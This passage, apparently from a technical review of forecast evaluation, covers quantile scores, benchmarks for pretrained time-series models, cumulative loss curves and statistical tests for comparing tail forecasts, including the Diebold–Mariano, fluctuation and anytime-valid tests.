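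A skill score also depends on the quality of the benchmark. Zens and Bijak's benchmark assumes constant volatility, which is a particularly poor assumption for surges, so some of the large gains in the upper tail reflect that assumption. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) uses a stronger benchmark, quantile regressions that include an index of financial conditions. On a version of the CRPS that emphasises the tails, the paper's model did at least as well as the regressions for 80 of 116 economic series.

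### Combining series of different sizes

The quantile score has the same units as the outcome. In the example data of Bosse and colleagues, Germany reported 106,987 COVID-19 cases in one week of 2021 and Italy reported 78 deaths in another. A 10 percent error is about 10,700 cases for Germany and 8 deaths for Italy, so the German cases determine the ranking in a plain average over both series. Bracher and colleagues point out that long horizons can dominate in the same way, because errors in cumulative counts build up over time.

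Machine-learning researchers often use a weighted quantile loss, which *Zeus* (2026) defines as twice the sum of quantile scores divided by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values. The division makes scores comparable across datasets with different units. Within a dataset, a series with outcomes near 1,000 still counts about a hundred times as much as one with outcomes near 10.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 144,000 series from fields such as energy, sales and health care. For each of 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length, it divides a model's CRPS by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. It also ranks the models within each combination and averages the ranks, so that no dataset can dominate. Ranks reflect how often a model does well but not by how much, so the two summaries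 can favour different models. In economics and finance, TimesFM had the lowest relative CRPS, 0.729 against 0.736 for Moirai-Large, but Moirai-Large had the better average rank, 3.17 against 4.83.

Averaging relative scores can give a result that depends on which model is the benchmark. If a model's score is twice the benchmark's on one series and half on another, the ratios average 1.25, which suggests that the benchmark is better. If the two models swap roles, the average is again 1.25, which suggests the opposite. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1 either way. Bosse and colleagues use geometric means and compare every pair of models on the forecasts that both submitted. Using only shared forecasts also partly prevents a team from gaining an advantage by skipping difficult weeks.

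Pooling countries yields more exceedances. With 100 months from each of 27 countries, a correct 99 percent quantile should be exceeded about 27 times. But surprises often affect several countries at once, and exceedances with a shared cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In 26 of the 27 countries, Zens and Bijak's best model for the upper tail included at least one shock common to several countries. Bracher and colleagues also note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to several related series.

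### Crossed quantiles and coarse grids

A model that estimates each quantile separately can produce inconsistent estimates, for example by putting the 10 percent quantile at −1.5, below the 5 percent quantile at −1.2. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. Pfarrhofer (2021), in *Tail forecasts of inflation using time-varying parameter quantile regressions*, acknowledges that separate models do not prevent it, although he did not see it in his own inflation forecasts.

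Sorting the forecasts repairs the contradiction and always lowers the unweighted sum of quantile scores. The score at level tau equals tau × (y − q), plus (q − y) if the outcome is below the forecast. The second part does not depend on tau, so swapping two forecasts leaves its total unchanged. The first part falls by the difference between the levels times the difference between the forecasts, here 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, whatever the outcome. This improvement is not guaranteed if the two levels have different weights. Since sorting can change a model's score, evaluators should do it for every model or for none.

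The total also depends on which quantile levels are used. For a perfect normal forecast, the expected CRPS is 0.564. Twice the average quantile score is 0.617 with the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.503 with the Hub's 23 levels, which include more of the extreme levels where scores are low. Weighted interval scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same levels.

### Beyond the outermost level

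Two forecasters who agree on every quantile from 0.01 to 0.99 get identical scores on the Hub's grid whatever happens, even if one thinks a once-in-a-thousand outcome is twice as bad as the other does. Adding level 0.001 to the grid would let the score reflect that difference, but not differences at more extreme levels.

Scoring the whole distribution does not solve this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for any proper score, a forecast can have a much heavier tail than the truth and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. They mix a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. This barely changes the expected score, but far enough into the tail, nearly all of the forecast's probability comes from the heavy-tailed distribution, however small its share.

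For example, suppose the truth is standard normal and a forecaster mixes in 0.1 percent of a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. The normal distribution practically rules out an outcome ten standard deviations below the mean, while the mixture gives it a chance of about five in a million. The mixture's expected CRPS is only about 0.00000002 above the 0.564 of a perfect forecast, so a tester would need an extremely long record to detect the difference.

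The theorem concerns properties of the extreme tail, such as how fast probabilities shrink far from the centre, so it does not invalidate the quantile score at a fixed level. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need only a high quantile or an expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond it, and that scores handle these better. Inferring good performance at level 0.001 from good scores at level 0.01 requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

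### What benchmarks for pretrained models measure

Pretrained time-series models are neural networks that learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Many developers compare them on GIFT-Eval, which approximates the CRPS with a finite set of levels, as *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) explains. The benchmark's published evaluation code uses nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, so a model's rank on the leaderboard doesn't measure the accuracy of its 5 percent or 1 percent quantiles. Many of the models don't learn these quantiles. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) puts the usual training range at 0.1 to 0.9 and says that reliable value-at-risk forecasts at level 0.01 generally require retraining.

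*t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model of that name, shows how much a nine-level score can miss. When a user asked for a quantile level below 0.1 or above 0.9, the model's original software returned the forecast at 0.1 or 0.9. TiRex, a pretrained model that issues only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, does the same. With both, outcomes fell below the supposed 1 percent quantile about 10 percent of the time. Extending the forecasts outward with exponential tails, which needed no retraining, lowered the scaled quantile score from 0.110 to 0.064 at level 0.01 and from 0.164 to 0.088 at level 0.99. The forecasts from 0.1 to 0.9 stayed the same, so a score over those nine levels does not change.

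There is some evidence that calibration at central levels carries over to the tails. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) checks four models on levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The two that were better calibrated overall, Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, also had small errors in the tails. For the other two, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, outcomes fell below the forecast for level 0.01 more than 11 percent of the time, an error of more than ten times the level itself. But four models are a small sample, and the comparison of t0's two versions shows that identical central forecasts can have very different tails.

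The levels a paper calls the "tail" may also be less extreme than the word suggests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses levels 0.1 and 0.9 for its tail test, and outcomes should fall beyond each of these one time in ten. The paper recommends testing further out, which is possible for models such as Chronos-2, which learns 21 levels including 0.01 and 0.99.

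## What a cumulative loss curve shows

An average score over many quarters does not show when one model did better than the other. A cumulative loss curve does. On each occasion, the tester takes the loss difference, benchmark minus candidate, and adds it to the total so far:

C(t) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t)

Here d(1) is the loss difference on the first occasion, d(2) on the second, and so on. On a plot over time, the total rises when the candidate's loss is lower than the benchmark's and falls when it is higher. The method works with any loss, including the quantile score at a single level.

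The plot became popular through research on share returns. Goyal and Welch (2003) proposed it in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Dividend Ratios* for forecasts of the equity premium, the return on shares above the short-term interest rate. Many economists believed that the ratio of dividends to share prices predicted this premium. The plots suggested that any apparent success came from two years, 1973 and 1974.

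Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, drew the cumulative loss curve for many predictors, including interest rates, inflation and company earnings. Their benchmark forecast was the average premium up to the date of the forecast, and each candidate was a regression on one predictor, fitted to the same past data. The loss was the squared forecast error.

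### Reading the slope, the jumps and the end point

The change in the curve's height between two dates is the candidate's total gain over that stretch, so the slope is its current advantage per period. The two models do equally well where the curve is flat. A jump comes from a single event that one model forecast much better. The curve ends at the full-sample total, which is the average loss difference times the number of occasions.

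The curve's height has no natural scale, and Welch and Goyal concede that the units are not intuitive. The slope also depends on how volatile the outcomes are. If the outcomes and both forecasts double, every quantile score doubles and so does the slope, although neither model has improved relative to the other.

The slope of a cumulative loss curve can change even when the underlying economic relationship hasn't. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives the example of a predictor whose effect on the outcome stays constant but whose variability changes. While the predictor barely moves, a model that uses it gains little over one that ignores it, but the gain becomes large when the predictor varies widely. Rossi therefore recommends testing the losses for changes, rather than the models' coefficients.

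The dividend-price ratio's record shows how much an average loss can leave out. In Welch and Goyal's annual data, the ratio did slightly worse than the benchmark from 1905 to the Second World War, better from then until 1975, about the same until the mid-1990s, and badly afterwards. More than half of its gains in its best stretch, 1937 to 1984, came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

The share of new equity in companies' total securities issues is an even clearer case. Of the predictors an investor could have computed at the time, only this one had a statistically significant out-of-sample gain in the annual data. Its out-of-sample R², roughly the percentage by which it reduced the benchmark's mean squared error, was 2.0 percent over the whole record but −15.3 percent over the last 30 years, and its significance came from the oil shock.

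Welch and Goyal therefore look for a curve that drifts upwards, even if irregularly, over more than one unusual episode and continues to in recent decades. They also want the predictor to be significant in the data used to fit it. Most predictors failed these tests. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov later checked the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones on data ending in 2020. Most had lost their support, though a handful still did reasonably well.

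### A steady gain and one lucky quarter

Suppose a benchmark loses 1 point in each of 40 quarters, except in the fifth, a crisis, when it loses 9. A steady candidate loses 0.1 less than the benchmark every quarter. A lucky candidate matches the benchmark in every quarter but the fifth, when it loses 5. Both gain 4 points on the benchmark in total, so their average scores are identical. The steady candidate's curve of cumulative gains climbs evenly, while the lucky candidate's jumps in the fifth quarter and is otherwise flat.

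The table also includes two common variants of the curve. The recursive mean is the average loss difference up to each date. The ratio of cumulative losses is the candidate's total loss so far divided by the benchmark's, so values below 1 favour the candidate.

| Measure | Candidate | After quarter 5 | After quarter 40 | After quarter 40, starting at quarter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative curve | Steady | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
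| Cumulative curve | Lucky | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Recursive mean | Steady | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recursive mean | Lucky | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ratio of cumulative losses | Steady | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of cumulative losses | Lucky | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The two variants are easy to misread because both spread an early gain over a growing number of quarters, so they drift back towards parity even when neither model gains on the other. After the fifth quarter the lucky candidate never gains or loses anything, but its recursive mean falls from 0.80 to 0.10 and its ratio climbs from 0.69 to 0.92. A reader could easily conclude that its advantage was wearing off. Both measures also respond less and less to new events. A gain of 4 points moves the recursive mean by 0.8 in quarter 5 but by only 0.1 in quarter 40.

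A ratio of cumulative losses has no units, so it can be compared across series. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, use one to compare quantile forecasts of US inflation from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019. They plot each model's cumulative CRPS relative to that of a simple model that uses only past inflation, and repeat this with weights that emphasise each tail. For forecasts one quarter ahead, with weights that emphasise low inflation, the model with the most predictors had the lowest ratio at first, but by the end it was roughly level with several others.

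This could mean that the larger model lost its advantage, or that an early lead was diluted as the totals grew. A cumulative curve would distinguish these explanations, since it falls only if the model loses ground. The record is also very short, at 23 quarters. Over that period, a correct forecast at level 0.05, the lowest that Kobayashi and colleagues use, has an expected 1.15 exceedances.

### The starting date

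Starting a cumulative curve later shifts it up or down without changing its shape, so readers can change the start by redrawing the zero line. Welch and Goyal print a second zero line on their plots for readers who want to begin in 1965. But the recursive mean and the ratio must be recalculated for each new start, because the early losses enter every later value. In the table, both candidates have a ratio of 0.92 over the full record, but starting one quarter after the crisis changes the ratios to 0.90 and 1.00.

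Moving the zero line does not show what would have happened if the models had been fitted to different data. In Welch and Goyal's annual forecasts, the ratio of company earnings to share prices had an out-of-sample R² of −1.8 percent when the data began in 1872, and +3.4 percent when the data began in 1927 and the forecasts in 1947. Changing these dates alters both the years scored and the regression's estimates. Anyone who reports a single starting date should therefore explain the choice, and readers should be especially suspicious of a curve that begins just before a crisis.

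### How a worse tail forecast builds a lead

The curve is harder to read at tail levels because its slope on most days is known in advance. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the quantile level is 0.01. The benchmark forecasts the exact quantile, −2.326, every day, and the candidate forecasts −2.0, which is too high. The outcome falls below the candidate's forecast on 2.3 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

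If the outcome is above both thresholds, the loss difference is 0.01 × 0.326 = 0.00326 in the candidate's favour. If it is below both, the difference is 0.99 × 0.326 = 0.323 in the benchmark's favour, which cancels the gains from 99 days with outcomes above both thresholds. If it is between the thresholds, the difference lies between these two values and depends on how far the outcome falls below −2.0.

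The earlier formula for the expected score of a normal outcome gives 0.02665 for the benchmark and 0.02849 for the candidate, so the candidate is worse by 0.0018 a day on average, or about 7 percent. But there is a 25 percent chance (0.97725 to the power of 60) that 60 days in a row have no outcome below −2.0. In those windows the candidate's curve rises by the same small amount every day, which looks just like a steady advantage.

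| Length of window | Expected change in the curve | Chance that the curve never falls | Chance that the candidate is ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | −0.11 | 25% | 41% |
| 250 days | −0.46 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 1,000 days | −1.84 | Almost 0 | 5% |

The candidate may keep its lead even after an exceedance, because a shallow one cancels only part of its gains. After a trading year, the worse forecast is still ahead almost a quarter of the time. A smooth rise in a tail curve may mean only that nothing extreme has happened yet, so a tester should mark the exceedances on the plot and count them.

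### Long leads between equal models

A candidate that has been ahead for most of the record looks convincing, but long leads are common even between equally good models. If the expected loss difference is zero and each difference is independent of the others, the curve is a random walk, like the running winnings in a fair coin-tossing game. Intuition suggests that the lead should change hands often and that each side should be ahead about half the time. Paul Lévy, a French mathematician, showed in the 1930s that this is the least likely division. According to his arcsine law, the probability that one particular side leads for no more than a share x of a long game is

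(2/π) × arcsin(√x)

In a long game of fair coin tosses, the probability that a given side leads at most 10 percent of the time is 20.5 percent. The probability that one side or the other leads at least 90 percent of the time is therefore 41 percent, while the probability that both sides lead between 40 and 60 percent of the time is only 13 percent. In half of all such games, the lead doesn't change in the second half.

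Each point on a cumulative loss curve includes the losses from all earlier quarters, so a single early gain can keep a candidate model ahead for years. A lead in 63 of 70 quarters is therefore not 63 separate successes, and by itself it shows very little.

The random-walk description also fits real curves reasonably well in long records. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) bases its tests on the assumption that the running sums approach Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The loss differences don't have to be normally distributed, but there must be enough of them that no single one dominates the sum.

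Score differences between tail forecasts are often not symmetric. For a standard normal outcome, forecasts of −2.76 and −2.0 have the same expected score at level 0.01. Over 60 days, however, the bolder forecast of −2.0 has at least a 25 percent chance of leading from the first day to the last, because it gains on every day that the outcome stays above −2.0. The conservative forecast can do this only if the outcome falls below −2.0 on the first day, which has a probability of about 2 percent. The bolder forecast also has about a 58 percent chance of being ahead on the last day. If the differences were symmetric, each forecast would have a 7 percent chance of leading throughout and a 50 percent chance of being ahead on the last day.

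The arcsine law is therefore only an approximation for tail scores. In short windows, a long lead for the bolder of two forecasts is even weaker evidence that it is better than the law suggests. Changing volatility adds to the problem, because if a curve moves mainly during crises, the model that scored better in the last crisis can stay ahead through years of calm.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

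The end point of a curve needs a yardstick, because a rise of 4 points may be large or small compared with the usual ups and downs. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists introduced in 1995, divides the average loss difference by its standard error. Written in terms of the curve, the statistic after n occasions is

DM = (C(n) / n) / √(V / n) = C(n) / √(n × V)

V is the long-run variance of the loss differences. The formula in Kunst's *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy* (2003) adds the ordinary variance to twice the covariances between differences one period apart, two periods apart and so on, usually with weights that shrink as the distance grows. The covariances matter when forecasts overlap. If the two models have equal expected loss and the record is long, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5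 percent level.

A single jump cannot make the difference between two models statistically significant, however large it is. If the loss difference is zero on every occasion except one, the average and its standard error are both proportional to the size of the jump, so the size cancels out and the statistic is almost exactly 1. The lucky candidate's gain of 4 points over 40 quarters gives 1.01, and a gain of 400 points in the same quarter would give the same value. With k equal jumps in the same direction and no other differences, the statistic is about √k, so it takes four such jumps to reach significance.

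For the bold tail forecast of −2.0, the daily loss difference has a mean of −0.0018 and a standard deviation of 0.0376. The test statistic should be around −0.8 after 250 days, and its typical value reaches −1.96 only after about 1,600 days, more than six years. On a window without exceedances, the estimated variance becomes very small and the statistic can strongly favour the worse forecast, which is one of several ways the test fails in the tail.

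The normal approximation can also fail when the benchmark is a special case of the candidate, as in Welch and Goyal's study. With enough data, a regression whose predictor has no effect gives the same forecast as the historical average, so the loss difference and its variance both shrink towards zero. Welch and Goyal therefore draw the bands around their curves using critical values calculated for this situation.

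Kunst objects to using the test to choose between models. Every economic model is only an approximation, so two models almost never have exactly equal expected loss, and he sees no point in testing whether they do. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't help a forecaster who has to pick one model. To show how common this result is, he simulated series from a model with two components and compared two simpler models, each with only one of them. The test found no significant difference between the two in about 90 percent of the cases.

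Each of these tests used only ten forecasts, so the result reflects the short record as well as the method. A forecaster who must choose today may reasonably take the model with the better score. But a cumulative loss curve that ends above zero is not enough to show that the candidate is better, and a non-significant result does not show that the models are equally good.

### Testing for changes in relative performance

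The Diebold–Mariano statistic uses only the end point of the curve, so it can miss an advantage that later reverses. Rossi compares two monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, using data from 1973 onwards. One assumes that the rate will not change, and the other predicts the change from the difference between British and American interest rates. Over the full sample, the mean squared error is 0.0245 for the no-change forecast and 0.0249 for the interest-rate forecast, and the difference is not significant in standard tests. But the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and lost its advantage afterwards.

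Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed the fluctuation test for such cases. The tester calculates a Diebold–Mariano statistic for a window of m occasions, moves the window forward by one occasion and repeats the calculation to the end of the record:

F(t) = (C(t) − C(t − m)) / √(m × V)

The numerator is the curve's rise over the last m occasions, so the test checks for stretches that are too steep to be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the two models have equal expected loss at every date. The tester rejects it if the largest absolute value of F exceeds a boundary. Because the test covers many windows, the boundary is larger than 1.96, and it depends on the window's share of the record.

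In the exchange-rate example, the statistic crosses the boundary in the mid-1980s. Rossi also applied the test to yearly forecasts of the equity premium. Several predictors beat a random-walk forecast for a while, as the yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds did in the 1950s. None beat the historical average, so even a brief advantage may depend on the choice of benchmark.

A short rolling window can isolate a brief advantage but contains few observations, while a long one blends good and bad periods. The rolling average can also change when an old observation leaves the window, even if nothing new has happened. With a ten-quarter window, the lucky candidate's average gain is 0.4 from quarter 10, when the first full window ends, through quarter 14. It drops to zero in quarter 15 because the crisis leaves the window.

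A significant change does not show what caused it. In their 2009 draft, Giacomini and Rossi compared how well an economic model of the euro area and purely statistical models fitted the data. The economic model seemed to improve dramatically from the early 1990s. This improvement disappeared when they removed trends separately within each window, instead of using a trend fitted to the whole sample, so it had come from how the data were prepared.

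### Choosing the break date after seeing the curve

Readers of a cumulative curve tend to notice its sharpest bend and compare the averages before and after it. An ordinary test of this difference is not valid if they chose the date because the curve bends there, since every random walk has a sharpest bend. The test would be valid if they had chosen the date in advance, for example because a central bank had announced a new policy.

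The one-time reversal test, also by Giacomini and Rossi, allows for this search. Part of it has a simple geometric meaning. Draw a straight line from the start of the curve to its end point. If the candidate's advantage were constant, the curve would wander around this line. The test measures the vertical gap at each date:

gap(t) = C(t) − (t/n) × C(n)

It then squares the gap and divides the result by V × n × (t/n) × (1 − t/n), the gap's variance if the advantage is constant. The tester calculates this ratio for every date in the middle 70 percent of the record and takes the largest value.

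The 5 percent critical value is 3.84, the square of 1.96, for a date fixed in advance. Giacomini and Rossi's draft gives 8.85 as the critical value for the largest test statistic over all the dates. A tester who searches for the best date but still uses 3.84 would find a false break in about two out of five long records in which the models' relative performance never changed.

The draft combines the largest gap with the square of the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic. If only the Diebold–Mariano part is significant, the evidence suggests one model was better throughout. If only the gap is significant, the advantage has changed and neither model is better over the whole record. If both are significant, the test does not identify a single cause. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural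 change, including one that allows for several breaks, directly to the average loss difference.

The same correction is needed when a tester picks the starting date or the best stretch of a curve after seeing it. Choosing this way is informative only when it fails to help the candidate. For many of their predictors, Welch and Goyal had difficulty finding robust significance even in the most favourable stretch of years, which strengthens their negative conclusion.

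Testing a growing curve after each new observation is another form of search. For this case, Giacomini and Rossi propose a boundary that widens over time. If two models were equally good over the first T occasions, the tester compares the Diebold–Mariano statistic for all the data up to a later occasion t with √(2.7955² + ln(t/T)). This boundary is 2.80 at the start of monitoring and 2.92 when the record has doubled, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

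All these boundaries assume that the curve behaves like Brownian motion, which is hardest to justify in the tail. At quantile level 0.01, a correct forecast has an expected 2.5 exceedances in a 250-day window, so the statistic of a fluctuation test can rise or fall sharply when a single bad day enters or leaves the window.

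## Proofs about how much data a tail comparison needs

The tests described so far assume that the running sum of loss differences behaves like Brownian motion, which requires many differences of comparable size. Coelho instead uses the formula for the quantile score to prove how many observations a comparison of tail forecasts needs. The proofs show why a year or two of daily data is usually too little, and why the Diebold–Mariano test can strongly favour the worse forecast with so little data.

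### What the forecasts alone determine

Let b be the benchmark's forecast and c the candidate's, both for the same lower-tail level tau, and let y be the outcome. The loss difference, benchmark minus candidate, is

d = tau × (c − b) + max(b − y, 0) − max(c − y, 0)

The first term depends only on the two forecasts, so anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. The other terms are the distances by which the outcome falls below each forecast, and both are zero unless there is an exceedance. When there is no exceedance, the bolder forecast gains exactly tau times the distance between the forecasts.

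An exceedance can change the loss difference by at most H, the distance between the forecasts. If the outcome falls below both forecasts, the last two terms differ by exactly H, however far it falls. The loss difference therefore always lies between tau × H in favour of the bolder forecast and (1 − tau) × H in favour of the conservative one. For the earlier thresholds of −2.33 and −1.88 percent, a fall of 5 percent and a fall of 20 percent give the same loss difference, although each forecaster's own score is far worse after the larger fall.

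### Why exceedances are the sample size

The number of observations needed to detect a difference is proportional to the variance of the loss differences divided by the square of their mean. If the distance H stays constant, all the variance comes from exceedances, and it is at most p × H², where p is the probability that the outcome falls below the bolder forecast. The mean is usually some fraction k of tau × H, the bolder forecast's gain on a quiet day. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean is then at most

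(p/tau) / (k² × tau)

If two forecasters differ by as much in relative terms at level 0.01 as at level 0.05, so that k and p/tau are the same at both levels, the comparison at 0.01 needs about five times as many observations. Multiplying the ratio by p gives the expected number of exceedances, which depends on tau only through p/tau. Both comparisons therefore need about the same number of exceedances, which is why Coelho calls that number the effective sample size. He recommends that evaluators report how many loss differences departed from their quiet-day value, which they can count from the forecasts and outcomes.

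The earlier example, a bold forecast of −2.0 against the correct 1 percent quantile of −2.326, shows how large the numbers are. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / Δ²

Here Δ is the mean of the loss difference and V is its variance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With Δ = 0.00184 and V = 0.00141, n is about 3,300 days, or 13 years of trading. The outcome falls below −2.0 about 75 times in that period.

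After about 630 days, a supervisor who only counted exceedances would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the candidate's threshold is wrong. Counting is faster than comparing scores here because the candidate's exceedance rate is more than double the correct one, while its expected score is only 7 percent worse. But a count can't replace a score for ranking forecasters.

### A minimum for every test

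A better test than Diebold and Mariano's might need less data, so Coelho also proves a lower bound that applies to all tests. For some pairs of forecasts, no test can keep both of its error probabilities at or below δ unless the number of occasions T satisfies

T ≥ tau × (1 − tau) × (H² / Δ²) × log(1/(4δ))

The two errors are finding a difference when the forecasts are equally good and missing a difference of size Δ. H is the distance between the forecasts, and the logarithm is natural. The bound requires δ < 1/4 and Δ ≤ tau × H.

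The proof uses outcomes that take only two values. Suppose tau is 0.01, the bolder forecast is −2 and the conservative one is −3, so H is 1. The outcome is −3 with probability θ and −1 otherwise. When it is −1, the bolder forecast's loss is lower by 0.01, and when it is −3, the conservative forecast's loss is lower by 0.99. The conservative forecast's expected advantage is therefore θ − 0.01 a day. If θ is 0.01, the forecasts are equally good, and if θ is 0.02, the conservative one is better by 0.01. Telling these two cases apart is like deciding whether a biased coin lands heads 1 percent or 2 percent of the time.

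Information theory limits how quickly anyone can do this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, and here each day adds at most Δ² / (H² × tau × (1 − tau)), or about 0.0101. If the total over all days is I, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least half of e^(−I). Keeping both at or below δ therefore requires I to be at least log(1/(4δ)), and dividing this by the daily maximum gives the minimum number of days. For δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 160 days. At level 0.001, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, it is about 1,600 days.

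These are minimums, and the actual requirement is much larger. The ordinary sample-size formula gives about 1,550 days for the coin at level 0.01, roughly ten times the bound. The theorem establishes that the requirement rises in proportion to 1/tau whichever test one uses. Coelho also constructs a test that achieves this rate, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The outcomes in the proof never go beyond −3, so the difficulty comes from how rare the exceedances are, not how extreme they are.

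A tester who makes stronger assumptions can sometimes need less data. If the outcomes in the earlier example were known to be normal with mean zero, every day would help to estimate the standard deviation. The forecast of −2.326 has the lower expected score whenever the standard deviation is above about 0.925. If the standard deviation is actually 1, about 650 days give an 80 percent chance of establishing that it is above 0.925, compared with 3,300 days for the score comparison. But this method infers the tail from ordinary days, and tail models often differ in how they make that inference.

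### Why the Diebold–Mariano test favours the bolder forecast

On a record without exceedances, the average loss difference consists entirely of the bolder forecast's small gains, and its estimated standard error reflects only how much the distance between the forecasts varied. Suppose the distance has a standard deviation half as large as its mean and varies independently from day to day. After 60 days without an exceedance, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 2 × √60, or about 15, in favour of the bolder forecast, which is overwhelmingly significant even though no outcome fell beyond either threshold.

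Coelho proves that, in large samples, the probability that the test significantly favours the bolder forecast is at least (1 − p)^T, the probability of seeing no exceedance. This holds even if the bolder forecast is worse. The proof assumes independent outcomes, scaled by a volatility that both forecasters know. The bound is about 37 percent with one expected exceedance and 8 percent with 2.5. When the two forecasts are equally good, a valid two-sided test at the 5 percent level would favour the bolder one in at most 2.5 percent of samples.

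The true rate is higher than this minimum, because a shallow exceedance often leaves the test result unchanged. In the example with forecasts of −2.0 and −2.326, 25 percent of 60-day samples contain no outcome below −2.0. Another 5 percent contain a single exceedance that is no lower than about −2.066, in which case the statistic still exceeds 1.96. The test therefore favours the worse forecast in at least 30 percent of samples.

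Coelho shows that these rejections have hardly any valid part for a more careful test to keep. He compares the true distribution with a second one that is identical above the bolder forecast but places every exceedance far below both forecasts. Under the second distribution, the bolder forecast gains tau × H and loses p × H each day on average, so it isn't better if p is at least tau. Nobody can tell the two distributions apart until the first exceedance.

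If a test wrongly favours the bolder forecast at most 2.5 percent of the time, that limit also holds under the second distribution. Under the true distribution, the probability that the test favours the bolder forecast is therefore at most 2.5 percent plus the chance of at least one exceedance. Suppose the bolder forecast is a correct one-in-a-thousand threshold and the record covers 100 days. The chance of at least one exceedance is then 9.5 percent, so a valid test can favour the bolder forecast at most 12 percent of the time. The Diebold–Mariano test favours it at least 90 percent of the time if the distance between the forecasts is constant.

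The argument covers only tests with an exact error guarantee. Approximate corrections, such as bootstrap critical values that account for skew in the loss differences, may still reduce the bias, but only simulation can show by how much.

### When the variance is infinite

The bias towards bolder forecasts fades as exceedances accumulate, but another problem can persist however long the record is. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, study loss differences with a tail index κ between 1 and 2, meaning that the probability of a value beyond x shrinks roughly like x^(−κ). Such differences have a finite mean but infinite variance, so the central limit theorem that justifies the 1.96 threshold doesn't apply.

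Frederiksen and colleagues divide the sum of the loss differences by the square root of the sum of their squares. Both quantities grow at about the rate n^(1/κ), faster than the usual √n, because the few largest differences dominate each of them. The distribution of their ratio therefore converges as the record grows, but the limit is not normal. It is the distribution of a ratio of two dependent variables from the stable family, a class of distributions that arises as the limit of such sums. If most of the largest differences favour the same forecaster, the limit is skewed. In the worst of their simulations, a nominal 5 percent test rejected a true hypothesis about 70 percent of the time, with both 1,000 and 100,000 observations.

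The loss difference can never exceed H, so for two fixed thresholds it cannot have heavy tails, even if the returns and each forecaster's score have infinite variance. The heavy tails must therefore come from the distance between the forecasts, which can change from day to day.

Frederiksen and colleagues show how this happens in GARCH-type models. The quantile forecast is a constant times the current volatility, so the score is the volatility times a term that depends only on the day's standardised shock. Under mild conditions, the volatility has a heavy tail. In a currency crisis, a GARCH threshold can move far out within days while a threshold based on the past 500 returns barely moves, so the distance between them becomes very large. For one such pair of forecasts of the won–dollar exchange rate, they estimate a tail index of about 1.5. An evaluator can check for this problem by plotting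 the distance between the two forecasts over time.

Their remedy is subsampling. The tester calculates the same statistic for every block of b consecutive occasions, where b is about 1.5 × √n, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as critical values instead of ±1.96. The method is valid in large samples whether the variance is finite or infinite, and the tester doesn't need to know κ. But it still needs exceedances, and a sample of 6,333 days gives blocks of only 119 days. At level 0.01, a correct forecast has only 1.2 expected exceedances per block, and about 30 percent of blocks would contain none.

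### Testing while the record grows

Giacomini and Rossi's widening boundary is meant for testers who check a growing curve repeatedly, and it relies on the Brownian approximation. Anytime-valid procedures keep their error guarantee however often the tester checks and whenever the comparison stops. The ones described here don't need the Brownian approximation.

Many of these procedures work like a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets, on each occasion, that the candidate will have the lower loss:

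wealth after t occasions = (1 + λ₁d₁) × (1 + λ₂d₂) × … × (1 + λₜdₜ)

The gambler chooses each stake λ before seeing the outcome and keeps it small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the candidate is never better in expectation, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, so a tester can reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

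Suppose the gambler in this game bets on the bolder of two forecasts at level 0.01. The largest stake that cannot make the wealth negative multiplies it by 1/0.99 on each day without an exceedance, so the wealth reaches 20 after 299 such days. The probability of going that long without a 1 percent event also first drops below 5 percent on day 299. With this stake, a single outcome below both forecasts would take all of the gambler's wealth, so a sensible gambler stakes less and needs more days to reach 20.

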